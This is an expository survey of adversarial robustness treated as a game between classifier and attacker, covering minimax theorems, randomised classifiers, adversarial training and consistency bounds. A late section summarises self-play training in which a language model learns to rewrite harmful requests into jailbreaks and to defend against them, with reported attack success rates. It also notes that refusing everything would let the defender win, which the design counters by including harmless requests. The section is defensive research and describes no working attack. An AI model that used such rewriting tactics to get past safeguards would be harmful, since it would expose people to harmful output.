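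A best attack always exists in this game, but a best mixture may not. The theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, meaning that for every δ > 0, some mixture has an adversarial risk within δ of the game value. The equilibrium is exact if the class is finite, or if the possible weights form a compact set and the loss never jumps up in the limit as the weights converge. The 0–1 loss usually fails this last condition, because classifiers that label an input correctly by ever smaller margins can converge to one that scores it exactly zero, which counts as an error.

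Against a fixed distribution of altered data, a mixture's loss is the average of its members' losses, so some member does at least as well. The adversary's guaranteed value when it moves first is therefore the same whether or not the classifier player may randomise. It follows that

$$\max_{Q}\inf_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\mu}R_\varepsilon(\mu)\;\le\;\inf_{f\in F}R_\varepsilon(f)$$

In the three-point game, these values are 3/4, 3/4 and 1. Any remaining gap comes from committing to a single classifier, and some classes have no such gap.

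### Convex classes

Bose and colleagues proved that min and max can be swapped without mixtures if the class and the loss are both convex. They also assume a convex distance and a generator that can be any measurable function, which in practice means any rule one could write down. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, taken by averaging their scores at each input.

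Averaging then replaces randomising. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss of an average score is at most the average of the losses. This holds at every input, including the worst one within the budget:

$$\max_{x'}\,\ell\big(\tfrac12 f(x')+\tfrac12 h(x'),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'}\,\tfrac12\big[\ell(f(x'),y)+\ell(h(x'),y)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the worst-case loss of a single classifier in the class, and the right-hand side is the worst-case loss of an even mixture of f and h.

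The game has an equilibrium when the class consists of all measurable functions or of linear functions of fixed features. For ordinary linear classifiers under the maximum norm, Bose and colleagues give the equilibrium explicitly. The classifier player uses the weights w* that minimise the worst-case logistic loss, and the generator moves each input x to x − yε sign(w*). If no entry of w* is zero, the generator doesn't need to randomise. If an entry is zero, its sign doesn't determine which way to move that coordinate. The same problem arises in the earlier game with a single weight θ and loss θδ, where θ = 0 is part of an equilibrium only if the adversary's δ averages to zero.

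Networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex class. For example, one network with a single hidden ReLU unit computes max(0, x), and another computes max(0, −x). Their average is |x|/2, which no single-unit network can compute, because it slopes on both sides of zero and the output of such a network is always flat on one side. Averaging two networks with 100 hidden units each generally takes 200 units. Bose and colleagues describe such classes as "almost convex" and expect networks to approximate the equilibrium, since large enough networks can approximate any continuous function. They did not attempt a proof for networks, and the related result they cite covers only certain architectures and gives only an approximate exchange of min and max.

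Requiring a convex loss is just as restrictive, because the 0–1 loss is not convex. Meunier and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good surrogate for the 0–1 loss in the adversarial setting. We may therefore learn little about error rates from an equilibrium of the cross-entropy game.

### An adversary that pays for its moves

The strongest case against pure strategies comes from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*. They begin with a game that does have a pure equilibrium. Inputs with two labels follow two bell curves on a line, and the adversary pushes every point towards the boundary between them as far as the budget allows. The best boundary stays where it was, so neither player wants to change. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as an artefact, because the adversary also moves points when doing so gains it nothing. They therefore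 charge it for moving:

$$\inf_{h}\,\sup_{\phi}\;R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi)$$

Here φ gives each labelled input a new position within the budget, and R(h, φ) is the error rate of the classifier h on the moved data. The penalty Ω is either the share of the data that the adversary moves or the average distance of the moves, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The class contains the sign of every continuous function, and both labels occur throughout the input space. Pinot and colleagues proved that no pure equilibrium exists under these assumptions.

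The reason is easiest to see when the adversary is penalized for the share of data it moves. For any classifier h₁, consider the strip within ε of its boundary on the side where it outputs +1. The adversary moves inputs labelled +1 from this strip across the boundary. It leaves inputs labelled −1 where they are, because h₁ already misclassifies them and moving them would incur the penalty λ. The strip now contains only inputs labelled −1, so the classifier player's best reply outputs −1 there. By the same argument, the best reply outputs +1 in the strip on the other side. The old attack is not the best one against this new classifier, h₂, so the adversary changes its attack too.

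Pinot and colleagues infer that an attack meant to work on every classifier is always strictly weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. This inference also requires that a best attack and a best classifier exist, because a game can lack an equilibrium even when its max-min and min-max values are equal.

They prove in their second theorem that a mixture of h₁ and h₂ has a strictly lower penalised risk than h₁ alone if the weight on h₁ is between max(λ, 1−λ) and 1. The table illustrates this for λ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.95 on h₁, showing the adversary's best payoff for an input labelled +1. Inputs labelled −1 are the mirror image.

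| Position of the input | Against h₁ alone | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side, within ε of the boundary | moves it: 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 | moves it: 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |
| Wrong side, within ε of the boundary | leaves it: 1 | leaves it: 0.95 |
| Correct side, between ε and 2ε away | leaves it: 0 | leaves it: 0 |

The penalty matters in the last row. The mixture makes these inputs newly vulnerable, because the adversary can push them into the strip where h₂ is wrong. But this fools only h₂, so the adversary would gain 0.05 and incur a penalty of 0.1. The condition on the weights ensures that the adversary leaves these inputs where they are.

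When λ is below 1/2, the weight on h₂ must be smaller than λ, so the improvement in the theorem is less than λ per input. With λ = 0.001, the improvement is below 0.1 percentage points. The theorem does not cover the standard game, where λ = 0.

### When every classifier is allowed

In the standard game with two labels, a single classifier is enough if the class is as large as possible. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, allow any measurable set A as the region where the classifier outputs 1. Write A^ε for A enlarged by ε, which is the set of points from which the adversary can reach A. If P₀ and P₁ give the share of the data with labels 0 and 1 in any region, the adversarial risk under the 0–1 loss is

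$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_0(A^{\varepsilon})+P_1\big((A^{c})^{\varepsilon}\big)$$

where A^c is the region where the classifier outputs 0.

Fan's theorem does not apply, because the average of two regions is not a region. Unions and intersections do the work instead. The adversary can reach A ∪ B from a point exactly when it can reach A or B. If it can reach A ∩ B, it can reach both A and B, though the converse may fail. For either label's share P, this gives

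$$P\big((A\cup B)^{\varepsilon}\big)+P\big((A\cap B)^{\varepsilon}\big)\;\le\;P(A^{\varepsilon})+P(B^{\varepsilon})$$

Set functions with this property are called 2-alternating capacities, and robust statistics has a theory of them. Pydi and Jog used that theory to prove that max-min equals min-max for any norm, any budget and any two-label distribution in ordinary d-dimensional space. A best region and a worst pair of altered distributions both exist, so the game has a pure equilibrium, in the sense that the classifier player uses one fixed region. The adversary's move is a pair of distributions, so it may still split the mass at a point.

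They also extended the equality to more general spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. Midpoints matter because the adversary can make two inputs with different labels indistinguishable only by moving both to the same point. If the inputs are 2ε apart, that point must be a midpoint. In these spaces the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria but not a best region. The game value equals a quantity from optimal transport, as Pydi and Jog had shown for equally common labels in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019).

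Other work supports and extends these results. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general sufficient conditions for the existence of an adversarial Bayes classifier, which is a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk. The extended version corrects two errors in the original theorem statements, one about whether the enlarged set A^ε is measurable. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves existence and minimax theorems for a very general class of surrogate losses, again with two labels.

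An optimal attack also determines an optimal classifier. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses a function that behaves like the probability of label +1 after an optimal attack. Outputting +1 wherever this function exceeds 1/2 gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. A proof in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses a test for proposed solutions. If a classifier's adversarial risk equals the lowest error that any classifier can reach on some permitted alteration of the data, both the classifier and the alteration are optimal. On the three-point data set, the constant classifier that outputs −1 has adversarial risk 1/2, and 1/2 is also the lowest error any classifier can reach after the attack that moves both outer points to 0. This classifier and attack therefore form a pure equilibrium of the unrestricted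 game.

These theorems reverse Pinot and colleagues' conclusion about attacks on unknown classifiers. When max-min equals min-max, an adversary loses nothing by choosing its altered distribution without seeing the classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that their results explain why attacks transfer between models.

### When does a mixture beat every member of its class?

Between two fixed classifiers and all measurable ones lie the classes that people train. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, found the exact condition under which randomising over such a class helps. They compare two quantities at each input: the total weight of the members that the adversary can fool one at a time, and the largest weight that it can fool with a single change. The difference is the matching penny gap, written π(x, y). For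 any mixture μ under the 0–1 loss,

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big]$$

In the three-point game, f₁ and f₂ both have risk 1. The gap is 1 − max(p, 1−p) at the middle point and zero at the outer points. Half of the data lies at the middle point, so the formula gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 for the even mixture.

A mixture is never worse than the average of its members, but it is only worth using if it beats the best single classifier in the class. This happens exactly when the expected gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk in the class. Mixing a good classifier with a much worse one therefore rarely helps.

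Linear classifiers in the plane can meet this condition. In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, half of the data lies at (0, 1) and has label 1. The other half has label 0 and is split equally among (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). The adversary's budget is 1 in the Euclidean norm. The lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier is 1/3, and two mirror-image classifiers attain it. Both withstand attacks at (0, 1), and each fails at one of the two points beside it. Both also fail at (0, −2), but the adversary has to push that input in a different direction for each. An even mixture of the two has a gap of 1/2 at (0, −2), which carries 1/6 of the data, so the mixture's risk is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

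Mixing classifiers can reduce the adversarial risk from 1 to 0, the largest reduction possible. Suppose all the data sits at one point, and the class contains every linear classifier whose boundary just touches the edge of the region the adversary can reach from that point. Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, because the adversary can move the point to where the boundary touches the region. But each such move fools only one classifier, so a mixture spread evenly over all of them has a risk of 0.

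At the other extreme, the gap is always zero for thresholds on a line, and randomising over them never helps. To fool a threshold, the adversary moves an input labelled 1 to the right and an input labelled 0 to the left. For each input, a single move of the maximum allowed length fools every threshold that the adversary could fool separately.

### Replacing a mixture with a single classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that, with two labels, for any mixture there is a deterministic classifier that does at least as well, though it may lie outside the original class. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture outputs 1 at x. For each α between 0 and 1, a threshold classifier outputs 1 wherever h(x) is greater than α. If α is drawn uniformly at random, its threshold classifier outputs each label with the same probability as the mixture.

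Learning α in advance would not help the adversary. Whatever α is, the adversary moves the input to where h is highest to make the classifier output 1, and to where h is lowest to make it output 0. The risk of a mixture of finitely many classifiers therefore equals the average risk of the threshold classifiers, and at least one threshold classifier does no worse than that average.

An even mixture of two classifiers has only two distinct threshold classifiers. One outputs 1 if either member does, and the other outputs 1 only if both do. The table applies this to both examples, treating the label +1 in the three-point game as 1.

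| Adversarial risk | Best member | Even mixture | 1 if either outputs 1 | 1 only if both output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, class {f₁, f₂} | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four points, linear classifiers | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In each row, the mixture's risk is the average of the last two columns. In the four-point example, the classifier in the last column outputs 1 inside a wedge where two half-planes overlap, and no attack within the budget fools it. A wedge is not a half-plane, so the classifier player can use it only if the class includes more than half-planes.

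With M members, the threshold classifiers are weighted votes, and there are at most 2^M of them. The same theorem covers defences that add random noise to the input. For each such defence, applying a suitable threshold to the probability of label 1 under the noise gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) instead makes a randomised classifier deterministic by fixing enough random draws in advance. With high probability, the resulting classifier has an adversarial loss close to the original's.

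Randomising over a class gains nothing if the class contains the threshold classifiers of its own mixtures. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that this condition holds for finite mixtures whenever the regions labelled 1 are closed under union and intersection. Thresholds on a line and the class of all measurable classifiers satisfy this closure requirement, but half-planes do not.

The class that Pinot and colleagues used also qualifies. The maximum and minimum of two continuous functions are continuous, and their signs give the union and intersection of the two regions. Finite mixtures therefore bring this class no benefit in the standard game, and the advantage that Pinot and colleagues proved comes from the penalty. When the adversary is penalised for each move, knowing α helps it avoid the penalty for attacks that would fail. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other. In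 the standard game with two labels, whether the classifier player needs to randomise depends on the classifier class.

Networks of a fixed size generally lack the closure property, since computing the maximum of two networks usually takes a larger network. A mixture may then be useful even though a vote would be at least as robust, because a mixture runs only one member per input while a vote runs them all. Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes the smaller amount of computation as part of the appeal of mixtures, but adds that existing ones have proved more vulnerable than their designers first claimed. The theory also covers only one attempt per input. An attack that fools an even mixture half of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time.

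### More than two labels

The threshold argument fails with three or more labels, because a single number no longer describes the probabilities of all the labels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a toy example by Trillos and colleagues in which the best classifier is random even though the class contains every measurable function.

A random classifier can have a lower adversarial risk than any deterministic one. In one example, a third of the data lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle, each corner has its own label, and the adversary's budget is half the length of a side. The adversary can move inputs from any two corners to the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must give each midpoint a single label, and a corner is safe only if both neighbouring midpoints have its label. Any two corners share a midpoint, so at most one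 corner is safe and the risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two nearest corners' labels with equal probability at each midpoint. Every attack then succeeds at most half of the time, and the risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can split each corner's inputs evenly between its two midpoints, where any classifier errs on at least half of the data.

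In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study discrete data of this kind and conclude that randomisation can play a crucial role in robustness when there are more than two labels. CIFAR-10 has ten labels and ImageNet has many more, so the two-label theorems do not rule out a benefit from randomising on these data sets, even for very rich classes.

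## Does training reach the equilibrium?

Training may never find an equilibrium, even when one exists. The existence theorems let each player pick an ideal strategy, whereas training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Because the loss is not convex in those weights, the steps may end at a poor solution. The attacks used in training are also approximate. Meunier and colleagues note that computing the exact worst case is usually NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on large problems. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) models imperfect players, such as an attacker that takes only a few gradient steps. In that model, the game's value approaches the ordinary value in the limit where first the maximising player and then the minimising player stops making mistakes.

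Perfect replies do not guarantee convergence either. Suppose Even and Odd take turns in matching pennies, each giving the best reply to the other's last coin. If Even shows heads, Odd switches to tails, Even follows to tails, Odd goes back to heads, and the cycle never ends. But over a whole cycle, each player shows heads half of the time, as in the equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) cites general results on both average payoffs and individual moves. Average payoffs converge to the equilibrium if a player has low regret, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed in 2018 that the moves themselves can keep cycling under a standard family of low-regret algorithms.

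### A linear game that cycles

Balcan and colleagues found the same cycling in a simple adversarial training game. The label y is +1 or −1, and the features are independent given the label. Feature i has mean yμᵢ, so its mean changes sign with the label. The classifier is linear and minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights. The adversary can change each feature by up to ε. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| > ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the adversary can cancel or reverse its mean.

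In each round, the adversary finds the worst change for the current weights, and the classifier player then trains to the optimum on the altered data. For example, a feature might have μ = 0.01 when the budget is 0.02. If its weight is positive, the adversary moves the feature by 0.02 against the label. Its mean for label +1 becomes −0.01, so the classifier player makes the weight negative. The adversary then reverses its attack, the mean becomes 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that no non-robust feature can keep a positive or a negative weight for two rounds in a row.

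The flips can do harm because these weights need not shrink towards zero. Balcan and colleagues show this using data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features that together predict the label very well. If there are enough weak features, λ is large enough and ε is more than twice each weak feature's mean, the weak features keep a share of the weight in every round, so the weights never settle.

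Yet the game has a pure equilibrium. The adversary moves each robust feature by the full ε against the label, but moves each non-robust feature only far enough to make its mean zero under both labels. Using such a feature would then bring the classifier player a penalty and no benefit, so its weight is zero. The adversary has no reason to change its attack, since moving a feature with zero weight has no effect. In the example, the equilibrium attack uses only half of the budget, because using all of it would make the feature informative again, with its sign reversed. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which ignores all the non-robust features.

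Training can find this classifier by another route. The exact formula for the linear worst case turns the game into a single minimisation:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. They compared it with alternating replies on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 and on synthetic data with 2,000 weak features and one feature that is right 70% of the time.

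| Experiment | Alternating replies | Optimal adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, clean accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Synthetic data, accuracy under attack | 0% | 70% |
| MNIST, budget 64/255, accuracy under attack after 10 rounds | about 20% | about 80% |
| MNIST, budget 96/255, accuracy under attack | 0% | about 50% |

On the synthetic data, optimal adversarial training gives up the weak features and keeps the accuracy of the robust one.

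These MNIST runs took five gradient steps on the weights between attacks. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. Compared with one step, the accuracy of alternating replies under attack was 10 points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. This surprised Balcan and colleagues, but it fits Danskin's theorem. The first step after an attack lowers the worst-case loss as well as the loss on the altered inputs, while later steps use an attack computed for weights that have since changed. Mądry and colleagues take one step per attack, so the cycle is mainly evidence against training for long on a fixed set of adversarial examples, and weaker evidence that standard adversarial training fails to converge.

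### An attacker that maximises errors

Even a training run that converges may solve the wrong game. As the three-label example showed, an attacker that maximises cross-entropy can overlook a change that causes an error. Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong label beats the right one. If f_j is the classifier's score for label j, the attack on an input x with label y solves

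$$\max_{j\ne y}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

A positive value means that the attack has found an error. If the true maximum is not positive, no change within the budget causes one. Solving this problem therefore maximises the 0–1 loss itself, but with a function that has useful gradients. The training algorithm, called BETA-AT after its "best targeted attack", repeats three steps:

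1. For each wrong label, run a separate gradient search for the change that raises its margin most.
2. Keep the change with the largest margin.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy at that altered input.

Maximising cross-entropy can miss an error that a margin attack finds, as a small linear classifier shows. It gives the input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for labels 1, 2 and 3. The input is (0, −1), the correct label is 1, and the budget is 0.8 in the Euclidean norm. The change that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the correct label's score from 1 to 0.2. Both rivals stay at 0, so the prediction is still right. The margin attack moves the input by about (0.57, 0.57). Label 3 then scores 0.57 and label 1 only 0.43, so the prediction is wrong. The first change gives a higher cross-entropy because it brings both rivals closer to the correct label, but an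 error requires only one rival to get ahead.

Robey and colleagues conclude too strongly that the usual surrogate game loses all guarantees of robustness. A wrong prediction gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the true worst-case cross-entropy at an input is below that, no permitted change to the input causes an error. But a high worst-case cross-entropy does not necessarily mean that an error exists, so training may focus on changes that cause no error.

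Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the final one. TRADES and MART are two popular variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
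| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA-AT avoids most of the loss of robustness late in training, but its lead is small if the defender stops at the best checkpoint. It also runs a search for every wrong label, nine per input on CIFAR-10, so part of the benefit may come from searching more thoroughly.

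BETA did very well as a test of classifiers that were already trained. On nine leading models from a public leaderboard, its results were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster. An existing targeted attack from that suite matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine, so the advantage seems to come from targeting one wrong label at a time rather than from the details of BETA.

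Neither the equivalence nor these experiments prove that BETA-AT converges for deep networks. Robey and colleagues cite a related result by Mianjy and Arora (2024), who obtained convergence guarantees for two-label problems by having the adversary maximise a "reflected" cross-entropy.

### What a surrogate guarantees within a class

With two labels, maximising cross-entropy and maximising the margin come to the same thing, but a surrogate can still mislead the classifier player. In ordinary classification, driving a convex surrogate to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum, provided that the class contains every measurable function. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, studies what remains of this guarantee for a limited class and for adversarial losses. The thesis writes H for the classifier class and calls its guarantees H-consistency bounds. In the notation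 used here, such a bound has the form

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-\inf_{h\in F}R_\varepsilon(h)\;\le\;\Gamma\Big(R^{\Phi}_\varepsilon(f)-\inf_{h\in F}R^{\Phi}_\varepsilon(h)\Big)$$

where R_ε is the adversarial risk under the 0–1 loss, R^Φ_ε is the adversarial risk under the surrogate Φ, and Γ is a non-decreasing function. A useful Γ is close to zero near zero, so that nearly minimising the surrogate nearly minimises the error rate. The full bounds also contain terms for what the class loses by having to use one classifier for all inputs. Unlike older consistency results, which describe only the limit, they apply to the imperfect classifiers that training produces.

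For adversarial training, Zhong proves that no useful Γ exists when Φ is convex or is the sigmoid loss, provided the class meets two conditions. It must contain the function that scores every input 0, and there must be an input around which one member scores positively everywhere within the budget and another scores negatively everywhere within it. Linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units meet both conditions. Γ is then at least 1/2 everywhere, even at zero, so a classifier that minimises the surrogate perfectly may have an error rate 50 percentage points higher than that of the best member of its class.

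A one-point data set is enough to see why. Put all the data at such an input and let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let a and b be the lowest and highest scores that f gives within the budget. The adversary picks a when the label is +1 and b when it is −1. Since Φ is convex and never rises with the margin,

$$\tfrac12\Phi(a)+\tfrac12\Phi(-b)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\;\ge\;\Phi(0)$$

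The function that scores everything 0 attains this minimum. But a score of 0 counts as an error for both labels, so its adversarial risk is 1, while a classifier that is positive throughout the neighbourhood errs only half of the time. The problem does not depend on how ties are counted. A function whose scores vary slightly around 0 has nearly the same surrogate loss, and the adversary can fool it on either label by moving the input to a point where the score has the wrong sign.

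Zhong's positive results give two solutions. One is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ. For linear classifiers whose bias may be as large as B, Γ is the excess surrogate risk multiplied by ρ/min(B, ρ), apart from the correction terms. This factor is 1 when ρ is at most B. The drawback is that the loss is flat on misclassified inputs, so its gradient doesn't help correct them.

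The other way is to assume Massart's noise condition, which requires the probability of each label to stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2 at almost every input. The coin-flip example violates it. Under this condition, the excess error is at most a constant multiple of the excess surrogate risk for the hinge and sigmoid losses. Clear photographs of distinct objects probably come close to satisfying the condition. The negative theorem therefore limits what one can guarantee for every distribution, but does not imply that adversarial training will fail on CIFAR-10. Zhong also derives smooth adversarial variants of cross-entropy with guarantees of this type, and these variants beat TRADES on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in every setting tested.

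### Algorithms for mixtures

If the classifier player may randomise, part of the problem becomes convex. Meunier and colleagues fix L classifiers in advance and learn only their probabilities. The adversarial risk is a convex function of these probabilities, even though it is not convex in a network's weights. Their oracle algorithm starts with equal probabilities. In each round it attacks the current mixture, measures every member's loss on the altered data, and shifts probability away from the members with high losses. If the attack gets each member's loss right to within τ and no loss exceeds M, the best mixture found in T rounds has an adversarial empirical risk within

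$$2\tau+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum. With ten classifiers and a maximum loss of 1, the second term falls to 0.01 only after 400,000 rounds. The guarantee also assumes an "oracle" that supplies near-optimal attacks, and nobody has one for deep networks.

A second algorithm doesn't need the oracle. It draws random points within the budget and replaces the maximum loss with a smooth average that gives most of the weight to the points with the highest loss. This problem is smooth and convex, and a standard accelerated method solves it with an error that shrinks as 1/T². A smaller smoothing parameter α brings the average closer to the maximum, but the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^{M/α}, which is about 22,000 for M = 1 and α = 0.1. Random points are also poor attacks on images, as the comparison with random noise on the panda photograph suggested.

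Neither algorithm trains the classifiers themselves. To train networks, Meunier and colleagues use a heuristic that attacks the current mixture, updates one randomly chosen member, and occasionally adjusts the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point under attack. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three, and twelve times with four. Each result is the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues say that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions.

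Pinot and colleagues had earlier proposed boosted adversarial training, which adds a second network to an adversarially trained one and chooses between them at random. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this defence was less effective against a stronger attack on random mixtures. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared several methods on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023). In the last column, an input counts as correct only if it is classified correctly under both attacks.

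| Method | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy attack | Score-difference attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, standard adversarial training | 80.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues, two networks | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues, four networks | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Xie and colleagues, four networks | 81.6% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

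Boosted training looks 3.6 points better than standard training under the cross-entropy attack, which uses the same loss that boosted training trains against, but it is 2.6 points worse under both attacks together. The method of Meunier and colleagues also loses its small advantage under both attacks, though it is still one percentage point better than standard training on CIFAR-100, a harder data set with 100 labels.

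The last row is fully randomised adversarial training, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose. In each round, every network in the mixture takes a gradient step, and the algorithm then multiplies each network's probability by a factor that falls exponentially with that network's loss. The attacker adds random noise to the usual gradient search, so that it samples from the damaging changes instead of always seeking the worst one. In theory, the attacker attacks the average of all mixtures so far, the same idea as averaging over a cycle in matching pennies.

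Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of roughly 1/T. In that version, time is continuous and the initial mixture covers every possible setting of the weights. The proof also requires the weights to move more slowly the longer the time horizon. Convergence thus comes mostly from shifting probability towards good classifiers that were in the mixture from the start. The four networks in the experiments cannot cover every setting of the weights, and the attacks targeted only the latest mixture rather than the average. The theorem therefore does not explain the measured gain of 1.8 points, which took about 4.4 times as much computing time per round as standard training. The comparison includes no single network of equal total size, so the extra capacity may explain some of the gain.

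### Training a language model to attack and defend

Recent work applies the game to language models, which may give harmful answers to cleverly worded requests. The attacker's moves are whole prompts, with no perturbation budget. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in both roles. The model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. Another model, the judge, labels the prompt and the answer, and reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely in each role. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

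The payoff has two zero-sum parts. The defender gains a fixed amount if its answer is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both. Both roles also receive rewards for using the required format, and the attacker receives one for keeping the intent of the original request, so the full training game is not zero-sum.

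For the pure zero-sum game, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as measured by the judge. They assume that a plain refusal always earns zero and that unsafe answers earn less. The defender can secure zero by refusing every prompt, so its equilibrium payoff cannot be negative. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's payoff below zero, so the pair would not be in equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that training converges to an equilibrium. Moreover, a refusal does not earn zero in training, and the two players share one set of weights, so neither can change its strategy entirely independently.

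Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. "Defender only" means training against a fixed collection of attacks. The training data for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations, to preserve the quality of their answers.

| Test | Original model | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
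| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The defender trained by self-play did better than the one trained against fixed attacks on three of the four attack sets, but it refused slightly more harmless requests. The starting requests came from WildJailbreak, so the largest gain is on the data closest to the training set. Self-play reinforcement learning took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, but the total times were about equal when both included practice on conversations.

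The attacks also changed. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while under self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30%. Game theory predicts this kind of difference, since one best reply is enough against a defender that never changes, but a defender that adapts can easily counter a predictable attacker.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that online self-play improves a defender well before training reaches an equilibrium. PAIR, an attack that refines a single prompt by trial and error, succeeded 21.8% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 10.8% of the time against the self-play version. At an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, no prompt would succeed unless the judge used in training had missed the harm. Liu and colleagues name two concurrent projects, AdvGame and WaltzRL, that also train models for safety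 through online play between several agents.

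## How is the size of a classifier class measured?

Several results so far depend on how rich the classifier class is, so to compare classes we need a numerical measure of this richness, or capacity. The standard measures are based on how the functions in the class behave on a finite set of points, or on how many functions are needed to approximate the class.

### The growth function and the VC dimension

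Let F be a class of classifiers with two labels. Its growth function G_F(n) is the largest number of different labelings that members of F can give to a set of n points. A set of n points has 2ⁿ possible labelings, and F shatters the set if its members produce all of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that F shatters, or infinite if F shatters arbitrarily large sets. Finding one shattered set of d points proves that the dimension is at least d, and showing that F shatters no set of d + 1 points proves that it is at most d.

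Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Intervals have dimension 2, because they can label two points in every way but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1.

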